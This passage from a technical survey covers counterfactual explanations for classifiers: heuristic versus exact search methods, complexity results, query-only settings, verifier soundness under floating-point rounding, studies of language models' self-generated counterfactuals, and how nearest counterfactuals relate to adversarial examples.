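DiCE, by Mothilal and colleagues, searches for several counterfactuals at once. Its original version extends the penalised objective to a set of inputs. Each should get the desired decision, stay close to the applicant and differ from the others. For models without gradients, a second version samples possible changes and keeps some that produce the desired decision.

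*Feature tweaking*, which Tolomei and colleagues published in 2017, is designed for forests and works through them one tree at a time. For each leaf that gives the desired decision, it changes the input just enough to reach that leaf and checks whether the whole forest now gives that decision too. It keeps the smallest change that works.

Feature tweaking can miss changes that would work, as the bank's forest of three trees shows. Approval takes two votes. Tree A requires an income above 4, tree B savings above 3, and tree C an income above 6. The applicant has income 3 and savings 2. Raising her income by just over 1 wins only tree A's vote, and raising her savings by just over 1 wins only tree B's, so feature tweaking rejects both changes. Raising her income by just over 3 wins the votes of trees A and C, so the method returns a distance of just over 3. Combining the two rejected changes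 would have worked at a distance of just over 2. If tree C had depended on a third feature, such as collateral, no single-tree change would have won more than one vote, and feature tweaking would have found nothing.

LIRE, by Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, considers combinations of votes but looks only at *live regions*, the boxes that contain at least one training example. It measures the distance to each live region with the desired decision and returns the nearest. There can't be more live regions than training examples, so the search stays fast even for a huge forest. It always returns a valid counterfactual if at least one training example received the desired decision. But if no past applicant had an income between 4 and 6 and savings above 3, LIRE would skip the box that contains our applicant's true minimum and again return a counterfactual at a distance of 3 at best.

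### Why finding a counterfactual proves only an upper bound

Suppose a model uses a single feature and approves anyone whose value is 3 or above, or −1 or below. The applicant's value is 0. Increasing the value from 0 raises the score, while decreasing it lowers the score at first, then raises it steeply just before −1.

A gradient search starts at 0, moves right and reaches approval at 3. It stops there, at a local minimum, because every small step back loses the approval. This proves only that the minimum distance is at most 3, but the true minimum is 1.

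Starting from several random points would probably solve this example. But with many features, the nearer region may be much harder to hit. If only 1 in 100 starting points leads to it, a search with 100 random starts still has a 37 per cent chance of missing it, and the agreement among those starts could then look like evidence that the region doesn't exist.

The other heuristics also leave some possible changes unchecked. DiCE samples a limited number of changes, EMAP produces one learned shift, and feature tweaking never combines changes from different trees. LIRE does check every live region, so its answer is a proven minimum among those regions, but its distance is only an upper bound on the minimum for the whole forest.

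### How far from the minimum

Measuring how far a heuristic's answer is from the minimum requires knowing the minimum, so the best evidence comes from models that exact methods can handle, where people least need a heuristic.

*Counterfactual Maps* also compares three heuristics with the proven minimum, using the same five datasets and forest size as in its test against OCEAN. In the table, a distance of 2 means twice the minimum. The distances include only valid answers, and a failure means the method didn't return one.

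| Dataset | LIRE: distance | Feature tweaking: distance | Feature tweaking: failures | DiCE: distance | DiCE: failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 2.3 | 1.6 | 93.2% | 2.8 | 2.2% |
| COMPAS | 1.1 | 1.0 | 41.4% | 1.0 | 15.1% |
| FICO | 1.3 | 1.0 | 63.0% | 1.3 | 16.6% |
| Pima Diabetes | 2.4 | 3.2 | 79.3% | 4.4 | 1.0% |
| Seeds | 3.4 | 1.9 | 78.5% | 4.8 | 1.0% |

The type of feature seems to matter a great deal. COMPAS and FICO contain only yes-or-no and categorical features here, and on these datasets the heuristics' answers are within about 30 per cent of the minimum distance. The other three datasets contain only numbers or ordered scores, and the valid answers are 1.6 to 4.8 times the minimum distance away. This is probably because a search can change a number by too much but can only flip a yes-or-no feature.

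Feature tweaking's distances look better than they should because they exclude the queries where it fails. On Breast Cancer, as the number of trees grows from 5 to 100, its distance falls from 2.4 to 1.6 while its failure rate rises from 69 to 93 per cent. The queries it can still answer may be the easier ones.

Parmentier and Vidal had found much larger gaps in 2021. Feature tweaking's total distance was 10.2 times the minimum on the Credit data, 15.9 times on Adult and 31.7 times on Online News. It found no valid counterfactuals on two of the eight datasets. With only 20 people per dataset, a few very bad answers could account for much of these totals. On COMPAS the ratio was 4.5, compared with 1.0 in the later study. The earlier study's version of COMPAS included two numerical features, which fits the pattern in the table. However, the studies also used different implementations of feature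 tweaking.

Some of the extra distance in LIRE's results may come from keeping its counterfactuals realistic. When Parmentier and Vidal required their exact method to return plausible counterfactuals, the average minimum distance rose from 0.03 to 0.56 on Credit and from 0.09 to 1.13 on German Credit, but it didn't rise on two other datasets. *Counterfactual Maps* compares LIRE with the unconstrained minimum, whereas a fairer test would use an exact method under a similar plausibility constraint. The paper also uses a reimplementation of LIRE, because its team knew of no official code. Vidal co-authored both comparisons.

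The heuristics weren't always faster, either. LIRE answered 1,000 queries in 0.5 to 24 seconds, but DiCE took 14 to 33 minutes. OCEAN, an exact method, was faster than DiCE on three of the five datasets. In the 2021 tests, OCEAN was also faster than feature tweaking on all six datasets where feature tweaking found an answer. So if a forest's owner has the thresholds, speed is a reason to consider LIRE, but not heuristics in general.

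Gradient searches on neural networks can do much better than these figures suggest. On small digit-recognition networks, the Carlini-Wagner attack came within about 12 per cent of the minimum on average, though it was much further off in many individual cases. Nobody can measure the shortfall directly on networks too large to certify.

### Errors that differ from person to person

*Counterfactual Maps* gives four worked examples from the Breast Cancer data. In one, raising one tumour-cell score from 4 to 5 changes the forest's prediction from benign to malignant, so the minimum distance is 1. LIRE makes the same change but also alters three other scores, for a total distance of 6. Feature tweaking changes a different score by 2. All three answers are valid, but only the exact one shows how close the case was to the boundary. A doctor who saw LIRE's answer might think that all four scores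 had to change.

LIRE's distance was 6 times the minimum in this case, and between 1.25 and 3.25 times in the other three. The averages in the table don't show this variation. Among people with the same minimum distance, an average ratio of 2 could mean that everyone gets advice twice as demanding as necessary, or that nine in ten get the exact minimum and the tenth gets advice 11 times as demanding as necessary.

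This is a particular problem for an auditor who compares groups. If women's counterfactuals are further away on average than men's, the model may be treating women worse, or the search may be less accurate for them. *Counterfactual Maps* warns about uneven quality, as do Parmentier and Vidal, but neither paper measures it by group. Parmentier and Vidal add that a heuristic can give the same person different answers from different starting points.

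A dishonest developer could exploit this instability. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), Slack, Hilgard, Lakkaraju and Singh trained models for which a standard search finds counterfactuals at similar distances for two groups. After a small, specific change to the input, the same search finds much nearer counterfactuals for members of one group. An auditor who ran the search without that change would see equal treatment, but anyone who knew about it could get favoured applicants approved with little effort.

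For example, in the one-feature model, the developer could add a small slope to the score just left of 0, so that a search starting at −0.1 moves left to −1 instead of right to 3. Two nearly identical applicants would then get very different advice.

Certified distances can't be manipulated in this way. If an applicant moves by 0.1, her distance to the nearest approved input can change by at most 0.1 under L1, L2 or L-infinity, because she could always undo that move first. For example, applicants at 0 and −0.1 have certified minima of 1 and 0.9, whatever the slope of the score between the two approval regions. The advice can still jump, because an applicant at 1 is equally far from both regions and a tiny move in either direction makes one of them nearer.

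### Asking a language model to explain itself

A language model can produce a counterfactual without search. After it makes a decision, a user asks it to edit the input so that it would have decided differently. Researchers call the result a *self-generated counterfactual*. The methods above can test their candidates on the model before returning one, but a language model that replies in a single message doesn't run itself on the edited input. Its answer doesn't establish an upper bound on the smallest change until someone submits that input separately and the decision changes.

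Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, carried out this check for seven open models on six datasets covering decisions about people, sentiment, logical relations between sentences, and school mathematics. Most of the counterfactuals for sentiment worked, but very few of those for mathematics did. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B had to revise a word problem so that its answer became 25. It changed one number, which made the correct answer 22, and it then answered 26 when solving the revised problem.

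The check has to take place in a fresh conversation. Mistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter model, produced no valid counterfactuals in mathematics by this standard. When the researchers left the earlier messages in view, 86 per cent passed, presumably because those messages contained the target answer.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues also asked each model to name the parts of the input behind its decision and then change only those. This raised Mistral Small's validity in mathematics from 0 to 72 per cent, but lowered Llama 3.3 70B's validity on decisions about people from 90 to 47 per cent. It didn't consistently make the edits smaller. They measured how much of the text changed but not the smallest possible change, since finding that would mean searching an enormous space of possible texts.

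Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, avoided this problem by making the space small enough to search completely. One task was to predict from age and education whether a person earned more than $50,000. With 80 ages and 24 levels of education, there are only 1,920 possible people. The researchers asked each model about all of them and so found the exact minimum for every person. They did the same for house prices, with 1,600 possible houses, and heart disease, with 1,936 possible patients.

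They tested seven models with two prompts, one asking for any counterfactual and the other for the smallest possible edit. Distance was the average difference across features, with each feature divided by its range, so the largest possible distance was 1. The table shows the results for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. Excess distance is the average distance beyond the minimum among valid answers.

| Task | Any counterfactual: excess distance | Any counterfactual: exact minimum | Smallest edit: excess distance | Smallest edit: exact minimum |
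|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.16 | 4.3% | 0.02 | 26.2% |
| House prices | 0.42 | 0.0% | 0.01 | 23.9% |
| Heart disease | 0.50 | 0.0% | 0.02 | 17.5% |

With the first prompt, all of o3's counterfactuals were valid, but many were useless. When it had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it chose the largest house in the dataset, with every feature at its maximum, 46 per cent of the time. With the second prompt, only about 40 per cent of its answers were valid, though those were very close to the minimum. On the income task, average validity across the seven models fell from 97 per cent with the first prompt to 36 per cent with the second. No model found the exact minimum more than 32 per cent of the time on any task.

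A suggestion that is too small could do more harm than one that is too large. A person who follows an oversized suggestion makes more effort than she needed to but gets the decision she wanted. If the suggestion is too small, she makes the change and still doesn't get that decision.

Mayne and colleagues ruled out several explanations. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern with three other distance measures and with 20 rewordings of each prompt. Its decisions varied slightly with the wording of the income question, but 91.4 per cent of its invalid counterfactuals stayed invalid under all 50 versions tested. Trouble calculating distances can't be the whole explanation either, because o3 picked the nearest of four candidates in all 1,000 trials.

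The models seem to make no attempt to predict their own decisions. In 30 reasoning transcripts from a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the model compared distances correctly but never checked whether its own decision would change. It often wrote as if some other model would make the decision. Mayne and colleagues then gave it a six-step plan that included predicting its own answers, but validity on house prices rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent. They suggest that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

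*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) extends this work to ten models from the LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 families. It tests whether each edit changes the model's prediction, how close the edited text is to the original, and whether the edit affects the words human annotators considered decisive. Its tasks use ordinary text, so closeness to the original again doesn't show how close an edit is to the smallest possible edit.

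The models in these three studies all date from spring 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better. Mayne and colleagues' test would be easy to repeat on them, because 1,920 questions are enough to find the exact minimum for every person in the income task.

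## How hard the minimum is to compute, and for which models

The main argument for heuristics is that exact methods can't handle the models people use. The evidence so far is mixed. Solvers usually prove the minimum within seconds for a forest of 100 trees, but MACE took more than 12 hours for a network with 20 hidden units. Complexity theory, which studies how computing time grows with the size of a problem, explains part of this difference.

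A problem is *NP-complete* if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and if a quick method for finding solutions would also lead to quick methods for thousands of other problems, such as timetabling, for which nobody has found one. A method is quick if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The running time of the known methods can double with each added feature.

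### Linear models, trees and networks

In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) study models with binary features and ask whether flipping at most k features can change a model's decision. This is the yes-or-no version of finding the nearest counterfactual under L0.

The minimum number of changes is easy to compute for a linear model, because it takes little more than sorting the features by how many points each change would gain. Suppose an applicant is 5 points short of approval, and flipping her four features would gain 4, 3, 2 and 1 points respectively. The best single flip gains only 4, so one isn't enough. The best two gain 7, so the minimum is 2.

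This shortcut works only if every flip adds the same amount to the distance. If the amounts differ, finding the flips that gain 5 points with the smallest total distance is a form of the knapsack problem, which is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as any NP-complete problem. The difficulty therefore depends on how distance is measured as well as on the model.

Decision trees are easy too, and so are *free binary decision diagrams*, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin, as long as no path tests the same feature twice. The method works from the leaves upwards and counts the flips needed from each test. Suppose a tree first tests for a guarantor, and having one leads to approval. Without one, the tree tests for a permanent job and then for collateral, and approval requires both. Our applicant has none of the three.

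1. At the collateral question, she needs 1 flip.
2. At the job question, she needs 1 flip to move on to the collateral question and 1 more there, which makes 2.
3. At the guarantor question, she can flip her answer at a cost of 1, or leave it and face the 2 flips below. The minimum is 1.

The computer visits each question once, so the time grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks with ReLUs. They do this by turning a known NP-complete problem, *vertex cover*, into a question about a network. An example of vertex cover is finding the smallest number of guards a museum needs so that every corridor has a guard at one end or the other.

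In a simplified version of their construction, the network has one feature for each junction, equal to 1 if a guard stands there and 0 otherwise. For the corridor between junctions u and v, it has one hidden unit:

ReLU(1 − x_u − x_v)

Each corridor's unit outputs 1 if both ends of the corridor are unguarded and 0 otherwise. The network approves an arrangement of guards if every unit outputs 0 and refuses it otherwise. It refuses a museum with no guards, and the nearest counterfactual under L0 is the smallest set of guards that covers every corridor. A fast method for finding nearest counterfactuals in networks would therefore also solve vertex cover quickly.

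The problem is hard even for networks with one hidden layer, but greater depth may make it harder. Barceló and colleagues show that it is strictly harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6, on a finer scale that treats k as small. Their result relies on an unproven assumption and applies to weights with few digits.

Even approximating the minimum is hard. Barceló and colleagues also show that networks can imitate any logical circuit. For a logical puzzle with 100 yes-or-no variables, one can therefore build a network that changes its decision if 100 of its features solve the puzzle or if 10,001 other features all flip. The minimum is at most 100 changes if the puzzle has a solution and 10,001 if it doesn't. A method that always came within a factor of 100 of the minimum would reveal whether the puzzle has a solution, and deciding that for arbitrary puzzles is NP-complete.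 The same argument works for any other fixed factor. So unless NP-complete problems turn out to have quick solutions, no fast heuristic can guarantee a counterfactual within a fixed factor of the minimum for every network.

For a network, a certificate that a counterfactual is minimal may be enormously long as well as slow to find. Showing that a counterfactual exists within a given distance only requires producing one, because anyone can run the model on it to check. There is no such simple evidence that none exists, and most complexity theorists believe that no proof system can keep all the proofs short.

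### Nearest-neighbour classifiers

A *k-nearest-neighbour classifier* stores past cases and gives each new input the majority decision among the k cases closest to it. With k = 1, an applicant gets the same decision as the most similar past applicant. Counterfactuals for this classifier can be hard to find, even though its rule is easy to describe.

*Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nearest counterfactual for a k-nearest neighbor classifier is quick to find under L2 distance for any fixed k, but that the problem is NP-complete under L1 distance.

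The difference comes from the shape of the boundaries between cases. When k is 1, the inputs closer under L2 to an approved past case than to a given refused one lie on one side of a flat boundary halfway between the two. The inputs closer to that approved case than to every refused case therefore form a convex region with flat sides, and finding the nearest point in it is a routine computation. A program can do this for each approved case and keep the closest point found. Under L1 the boundary between two cases can bend, so the regions may not be convex.

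Even the "quick" method soon becomes impractical as k grows. With k = 5, the program must choose three approved cases to be among the neighbours and two refused cases to ignore. With 500 approved and 500 refused cases, that makes about 2.6 trillion regions. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues prove, under widely held assumptions, that no method can avoid this kind of growth with k.

In practice, explanations for k = 1 took under two minutes to compute on datasets with hundreds of features and thousands of cases, even for the NP-hard versions. For one handwritten 4, the smallest number of pixels that had to change for the classifier to label it a 9 was 13 of 784, where each pixel was black or white.

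Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues, in *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*, find exact L1 counterfactuals for larger k by first solving a simplified problem. They leave out most of the refused cases and group the approved ones, treating every member of a group as if it were as close as the nearest. Both changes can only make approval easier, so the simplified minimum is a lower bound on the true one. If the full classifier approves the solution, that solution is the true minimum. If not, they restore refused cases near it, split the groups there and solve again, and the lower bound never falls between rounds.

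The table summarises these results and adds the problem of finding the smallest sufficient set, which is the smallest set of features whose values fix the decision regardless of the other features' values.

| Model and distance | Nearest counterfactual | Smallest sufficient set |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, yes-or-no features, L0 | quick | quick |
| Decision tree, yes-or-no features, L0 | quick | NP-complete |
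| ReLU network, yes-or-no features, L0 | NP-complete | probably harder than NP-complete |
| Nearest neighbour, L2, fixed k | quick | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbour, L1 | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Nearest neighbour, yes-or-no features, L0 | NP-complete | NP-hard |

Smallest sufficient sets are hard to find even for a single decision tree. This is a reason to prefer contrastive sets when guaranteeing which features matter, since a nearest counterfactual under L0 gives the smallest contrastive set.

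Constraints can also make the minimum hard to compute for a model where it would otherwise be easy. *Hard to Explain* (2024) shows that if a neural network judges whether a counterfactual is plausible, the problem is in the same complexity class for a linear model as for a neural network.

### When one can only query the model

All these results assume access to the whole model. A bank that buys its credit scores from another company can only query the model. Suppose its applicants have 20 yes-or-no features, and a search has found a counterfactual that changes 5 of them. To prove that it is minimal, the bank must rule out all 6,195 inputs that change 4 or fewer.

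If the bank tries 6,194 of the 6,195 closer inputs and the model refuses them all, the bank still can't certify that the counterfactual is minimal, because a model that approves the last input would have given the same answers. So it has to try all 6,195. If it tries a random 90 per cent of them, it has a 10 per cent chance of missing a single hidden approval. With 100 features, the number of closer inputs is about 4.1 million, and with continuous features it is infinite.

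To do better, the bank must know something about the model in advance. Suppose the seller guarantees that the score rises by at most 2 points per unit of distance. If an applicant is 2 points short, the bank can then prove with one query that no counterfactual is less than 1 unit away.

Knowing that a model is *monotone* also helps, meaning that changing a feature in the favourable direction never turns an approval into a refusal. *A query-optimal algorithm for finding counterfactuals* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2022) uses this property to rule out many inputs at once. Suppose the bank fixes 3 of the 20 features and sets the other 17 to their most favourable values. If the model still refuses, it must refuse all 131,072 combinations of those 17 features.

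Their algorithm explores a decision tree equivalent to the model, without building the whole tree. It first follows the applicant's path. If flipping a single feature can change the decision, that feature must be on her path, because the tree tests no other features for her. To find changes to two features, the algorithm follows the paths that branch off after one flip, and so on for larger changes.

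Suppose there are 1,000 features, no path has more than 20 questions, and the nearest counterfactual changes 3 features. The algorithm then takes at most about 19,000 steps through the tree, though each step may take several queries. Trying every change to 3 or fewer features could take about 167 million queries.

In general, the number of queries depends on the model's *sensitivity*, S. For any input, one can count the features that could each change the decision alone, and S is the largest such count. If the nearest counterfactual changes Δ of the d features, the algorithm needs at most

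S^O(Δ) × log d

queries, where O(Δ) means at most a constant multiple of Δ. It finds all the nearest counterfactuals with high probability, though not with certainty.

Blanc and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better. Their example is a monotone model that approves anyone with at least 4 of 20 favourable features, and also anyone whose only favourable features are one secret combination of 3. There are 1,140 possible combinations, and each refusal rules out only the one tested. After 113 queries, an algorithm has at most a 10 per cent chance of naming the right combination for an applicant who has none of the features.

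Searches that change one feature at a time use more queries than necessary. Suppose only one of 1,024 features matters, and nobody knows which. Trying them one at a time could take more than 1,000 queries. Flipping half of them together shows which half contains the important one, so repeated halving finds it in 10.

However, the bank can't prove that a model is monotone just by querying it, because a single exception would be as hard to find as a single hidden approval. The guarantee therefore depends on what the seller says about the model or how the seller built it.

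### Hard in theory, solved in seconds

An NP-completeness result is about how hard the worst cases in a class of models become as the models grow. It doesn't show whether the models people train are among those worst cases, or how large a model has to be before the difficulty appears. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases as a limitation of their analysis.

Finding the nearest counterfactual is easy for a single tree but hard for a forest, where a change that wins one tree's vote may lose another's. We can show this by building the museum problem into a forest. For three corridors, the forest has three trees that each approve if their corridor has a guard, and two trees that always refuse. A majority of the five trees then approves only if every corridor has a guard. The same construction works for any number of corridors, so finding the nearest counterfactual for a forest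 is NP-complete too.

Yet CPCF and OCEAN almost always proved the minimum for forests of 100 trees. Forests trained on credit records evidently produce few problems as hard as the worst case. The problem is also NP-complete for the small network on which MACE failed, so NP-completeness alone can't explain why the forests took seconds and the network took hours. The difference depends more on how many cases the solver can rule out at once. Mohammadi and colleagues cut the time for networks of the same size by tightening the bounds, which didn't change the problem's complexity.

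"Quick" here means quick relative to the model's size, so a search can still take a long time if the model is large. *Counterfactual Maps* converts a forest into a single tree, which makes the nearest counterfactual easy to find, but the tree can be exponentially larger than the forest.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

The most systematic evidence on neural networks comes from an annual competition between verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams entered, up from eight in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025). In 2026, the organisers ran all the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Each benchmark had a limit of six hours, enough for 100 questions at 3.6 minutes each. A correct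 answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout scored nothing.

The benchmarks included a vision transformer and VGG-16, an image classifier whose standard version has about 138 million weights. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) says that leading verifiers can check robustness for networks with more than a million neurons.

Certified counterfactuals are further off than these sizes suggest. A competition problem covers one fixed region, often a very small one around an image, whereas certifying a minimum means proving that the prediction stays the same in a region that extends almost to the nearest counterfactual. De Palma and colleagues write that, with the standard approach to verified explanations, even finding one counterfactual can become infeasible for networks with hundreds of thousands of ReLUs.

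The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines branch and bound with fast calculations of how high or low a network's outputs can go. An *incomplete* verifier may rely on such calculations alone. It can return "proved" or "unknown", and "proved" is enough for a lower bound.

For example, suppose a fraud detector raises an alarm if the sum of two changes in an account, a and b, is at least 2 or at most −2. It has two hidden units, ReLU(a + b) and ReLU(−a − b), and raises the alarm when their outputs total at least 2. If each change is at most r in size, each unit outputs at most 2r. A simple verifier adds these limits to get a limit of 4r on the total, so it can prove that there is no alarm only when r is below 0.5.

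The true L-infinity minimum is 1, where a and b both equal 1. The simple verifier gives a lower bound of only 0.5 because it doesn't account for the two units never being active together. This bound is still correct, and together with the counterfactual at distance 1 it gives an optimality gap of 0.5. Branch and bound would consider the cases a + b ≥ 0 and a + b < 0 separately. In each case only one unit can be active, so the limit falls to 2r and the lower bound rises to 1.

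An "unknown" result from an incomplete verifier does not show that a counterfactual exists. A binary search that relies on such a verifier finds the largest distance within which the verifier can prove there is no counterfactual, and this may be much smaller than the minimum. For a large network, this lower bound may be the best certificate available.

### Proofs about numbers the computer doesn't use

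Even when a solver finishes, its proof may apply to a slightly different problem. For example, CPCF and OCEAN ignore counterfactuals for which the desired class outscores the others by less than a tiny margin, because many solvers can't handle strict inequalities such as "more than 10".

Contardo and colleagues describe an earlier integer program for nearest-neighbour classifiers that can occasionally rule out every answer, because it requires the k nearest cases to be closer than the others by a small margin. If all the stored cases are identical and approved, the classifier approves everyone, but the program finds no solution because no case is closer than another. Their own constraint-programming version uses only whole numbers, so they rescale the features, and they acknowledge that some solutions may be lost.

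Solvers also have *tolerances*, which let them accept a solution that misses a constraint by a tiny amount. Ladner and colleagues explain that earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the constraints within a tolerance. If one tool proved that no counterexample existed and another submitted one that was valid only within the tolerance, the judges could in principle mark both answers correct.

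In 2026, the organisers required every submitted input to lie exactly within the permitted region and ran the network on it with a fixed version of the software. If the network's output missed the required condition by at most 0.0001, the tool still earned full points, but its answer no longer counted against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues call this a compromise. The results are reproducible, but a borderline input could still produce a different result on another system.

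Systems can differ because computers store most numbers in *floating-point* form, with a limited number of digits, and round after every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that this makes the order of operations matter. In standard double precision, adding 1 to 10¹⁶ and then subtracting 10¹⁶ gives 0, but subtracting 10¹⁶ from itself first and then adding 1 gives 1. Many verifiers model networks using exact real numbers, so their proofs may not hold for the network that actually runs.

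Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding errors to attack MIPVerify, the verifier by Tjeng and colleagues. They gradually changed the brightness of an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small change would alter the network's answer. They then found the image within the permitted range of changes that came closest to getting a different answer, and made random changes to it, each of at most 0.0000002 per pixel. Eventually rounding errors changed the real network's answer, although MIPVerify had "proved" this impossible. Different implementations of the same network round differently, so they had to search separately for each one.

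These attacks work very close to the decision boundary, where nearest counterfactuals also usually lie. An applicant who makes exactly the certified minimum change could therefore be refused because the bank's server rounds differently from the computer that produced the explanation.

If the rounding error has a known bound, a margin on each side of the score threshold can solve the problem. Under the original loan rule, the applicant has a score of 8 and needs 10. Suppose rounding can change her score by at most 0.01. The bank can recommend an income rise of 1.005, which brings the exact score to 10.01, so she is sure to pass even after rounding. It can also prove that any change with an L1 distance below 0.995 leaves the exact score below 9.99, which rounding cannot raise to 10. The real system's minimum therefore lies between 0.995 and 1.005.

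Finding a reliable limit on the rounding error is harder for a network with millions of operations. Jia and Rinard suggest that verifiers should model the rounding exactly or allow for the largest error it could cause. They also suggest using *quantised* networks, which avoid floating-point arithmetic.

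## Whether the nearest counterfactual explains the decision or only fools the model

A certified minimum can be correct and still be useless to a person as an explanation. On the standard digit classifier that Carlini and colleagues tested in 2017, the proven minimum for changing the classification from one digit to another averaged 0.038 under L-infinity, which means the largest change to any pixel was on average about 4 per cent of the brightness range. A picture of a 3 that has changed this little still looks like a 3 to a person, even if the network classifies it as a 9. The resulting explanation is that the network would have classified the original as a 9 if a few hundred pixels had been slightly lighter or darker.

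Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, point out that the closest counterfactuals can look like adversarial examples, which makes them less suitable as explanations. A better solver can make this worse, because minimisation removes every part of the change that isn't needed to switch the model's answer. For example, turning a 3 into a real 9 means closing the loop at the top. If the network will switch its answer from 3 to 9 without the loop, a perfect search leaves the loop out, while a less thorough one might keep some of what a person would recognise.

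The same thing can happen with loans. In an example from Freiesleben, a bank's model has learned from old records that customers with more pets are more likely to repay. A refused applicant claims two more pets than she has and gets the loan. If no smaller change would get her approved, "two more pets" is also her nearest counterfactual. It's poor advice, since getting more pets wouldn't make her more likely to repay. But it's a true statement about the model, and an auditor would want to know it. The critics' objection is therefore strongest when the explanation is meant for the person the decision affects. For a developer, a tiny certified minimum is useful evidence that the model is fragile.

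### One object or two

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but they saw two differences. Counterfactual searches should use distances that favour a few clear changes, and adversarial examples are often inputs that could never occur.

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, argue that counterfactuals and adversarial examples are formally equivalent. According to Freiesleben, they reject both differences that Wachter draws between the two. A badly chosen distance gives less relevant counterfactuals, but they are still counterfactuals. And people have carried out adversarial attacks in the physical world, so adversarial inputs can't be impossible. Browne and Swift think the real difference is one of meaning, because a person can talk about "salary" and "outstanding loan" but not about the brightness of a single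 pixel. To explain image classifiers well, researchers would first have to work out what the network's hidden layers represent.

Freiesleben considers misclassification a more important difference than closeness. An attacker can use an input that is further away than necessary, and may prefer one because it fools more models. Similarly, a counterfactual slightly too far away may still be a relevant explanation. But an input that the model classifies correctly is useless in an attack.

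He also gives counterexamples to Browne and Swift. Ballet and colleagues made adversarial examples for tabular data by changing features that experts considered irrelevant, so readable features don't prevent attacks. Other researchers have produced apparently meaningful counterfactuals for images without first interpreting the network's hidden layers.

The same search tends to give sensible advice about loans but noise for images. Freiesleben attributes this to training images covering only a minute part of the space of possible images. The network still has to give every other image one of a few labels, with little data to guide it. Training images from different classes also lie far apart. The closest input with a different label is therefore likely to come from a region where the network is unreliable. Tables usually have fewer features, which depend on one another in simpler ways, and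 searches on them often include extra constraints. On this account the risk is a matter of degree, and a table with dozens of numerical columns may have some of the same trouble as an image.

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) identify conditions under which popular methods for finding counterfactuals and adversarial examples are equivalent. They also derive upper bounds on the distance between the two kinds of methods' solutions and check those bounds on several real datasets.

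The original loan rule shows how two such methods can converge. DeepFool, the image attack, jumps straight to the boundary under L2 by raising income by 0.8 and savings by 0.4, a distance of 0.894. Wachter's method, with squared L2 distance in its objective, moves in exactly the same direction but stops short by

0.894 ÷ (1 + 5λ)

where λ is the weight on reaching the target score. With λ = 1, the two answers are 0.149 apart. With λ = 10, they are 0.018 apart, and the gap keeps shrinking as λ grows. With a large λ, nobody could tell from the result whether an attacker or a bank had run the search.

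A solver can't use Freiesleben's definitions to avoid adversarial examples either, because the true label of a new input may be unknown. Giving up on minimality would bring back the problem of unnecessary changes. The three remaining options are to change the model, change the distance or restrict which inputs count.

### Changing the model or the distance

In *Adversarial Explanations for Understanding Image Classification Decisions and Improved Neural Network Robustness*, Woods, Chen and Teuscher (2019) change the model by training it to resist attacks, and then use attacks on it as explanations. If a network resists small changes, an attack has to add something visible, which may show which features the network uses. In one example, the network had failed to recognise a tabby cat. The change that moved its prediction towards "tabby cat" brought out the stripes and whiskers, which had been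 too faint in the original photograph.

This seems to reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, Woods and colleagues' network classified 68.4 per cent of unaltered images correctly, compared with 90.9 per cent for a network that Madry's group had trained against attacks. Their network was more accurate than Madry's only under attacks above a certain strength, though changes of that strength were still too small for people to notice. The networks also differed in architecture, so the training method may not account for the whole gap. A hospital might still prefer the more accurate network to the one with better explanations. Woods and colleagues found their explanations by following gradients, which doesn't prove that any of them is minimal.

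Another option is to keep the model and change how distance is measured, for example by comparing features in one of the network's last layers instead of pixels. Freiesleben calls this promising but has two doubts. Some of these features respond to several unrelated things, so a small distance between them may not mean that the images are similar. Adversarial images also look almost identical to the originals, so any distance that agrees with human judgement will place them close to the originals too. If the network hasn't learned the features that people use, the nearest counterfactual may still be adversarial, even with a very good distance measure.

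### Certifying the nearest plausible input

Researchers who favour exact methods can instead add a plausibility constraint and certify the minimum among the inputs that satisfy it. Khouna and colleagues do this with isolation forests, which treat a point as unusual if a few random cuts are enough to isolate it. They train a separate forest for each class, using only that class's training examples. For a loan, the constraint would therefore test whether the counterfactual resembles approved applicants, not applicants in general.

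It works in four steps:

1. Each tree gives the input a path length, which is the number of cuts on the way to its leaf. If several training examples share the leaf, the method adds a correction for the further cuts that would have separated them.
2. The method averages the path lengths over all the trees. Call the average H.
3. It converts H into an anomaly score, 2^(−H/c), where c depends on how many examples each tree was grown from. With 256 examples, c is about 10.2. An average path of 10.2 then gives a score of 0.5, and a path half as long gives 0.71, which is more unusual.
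4. The user decides what share of the training examples should count as outliers, and this sets the highest acceptable score.

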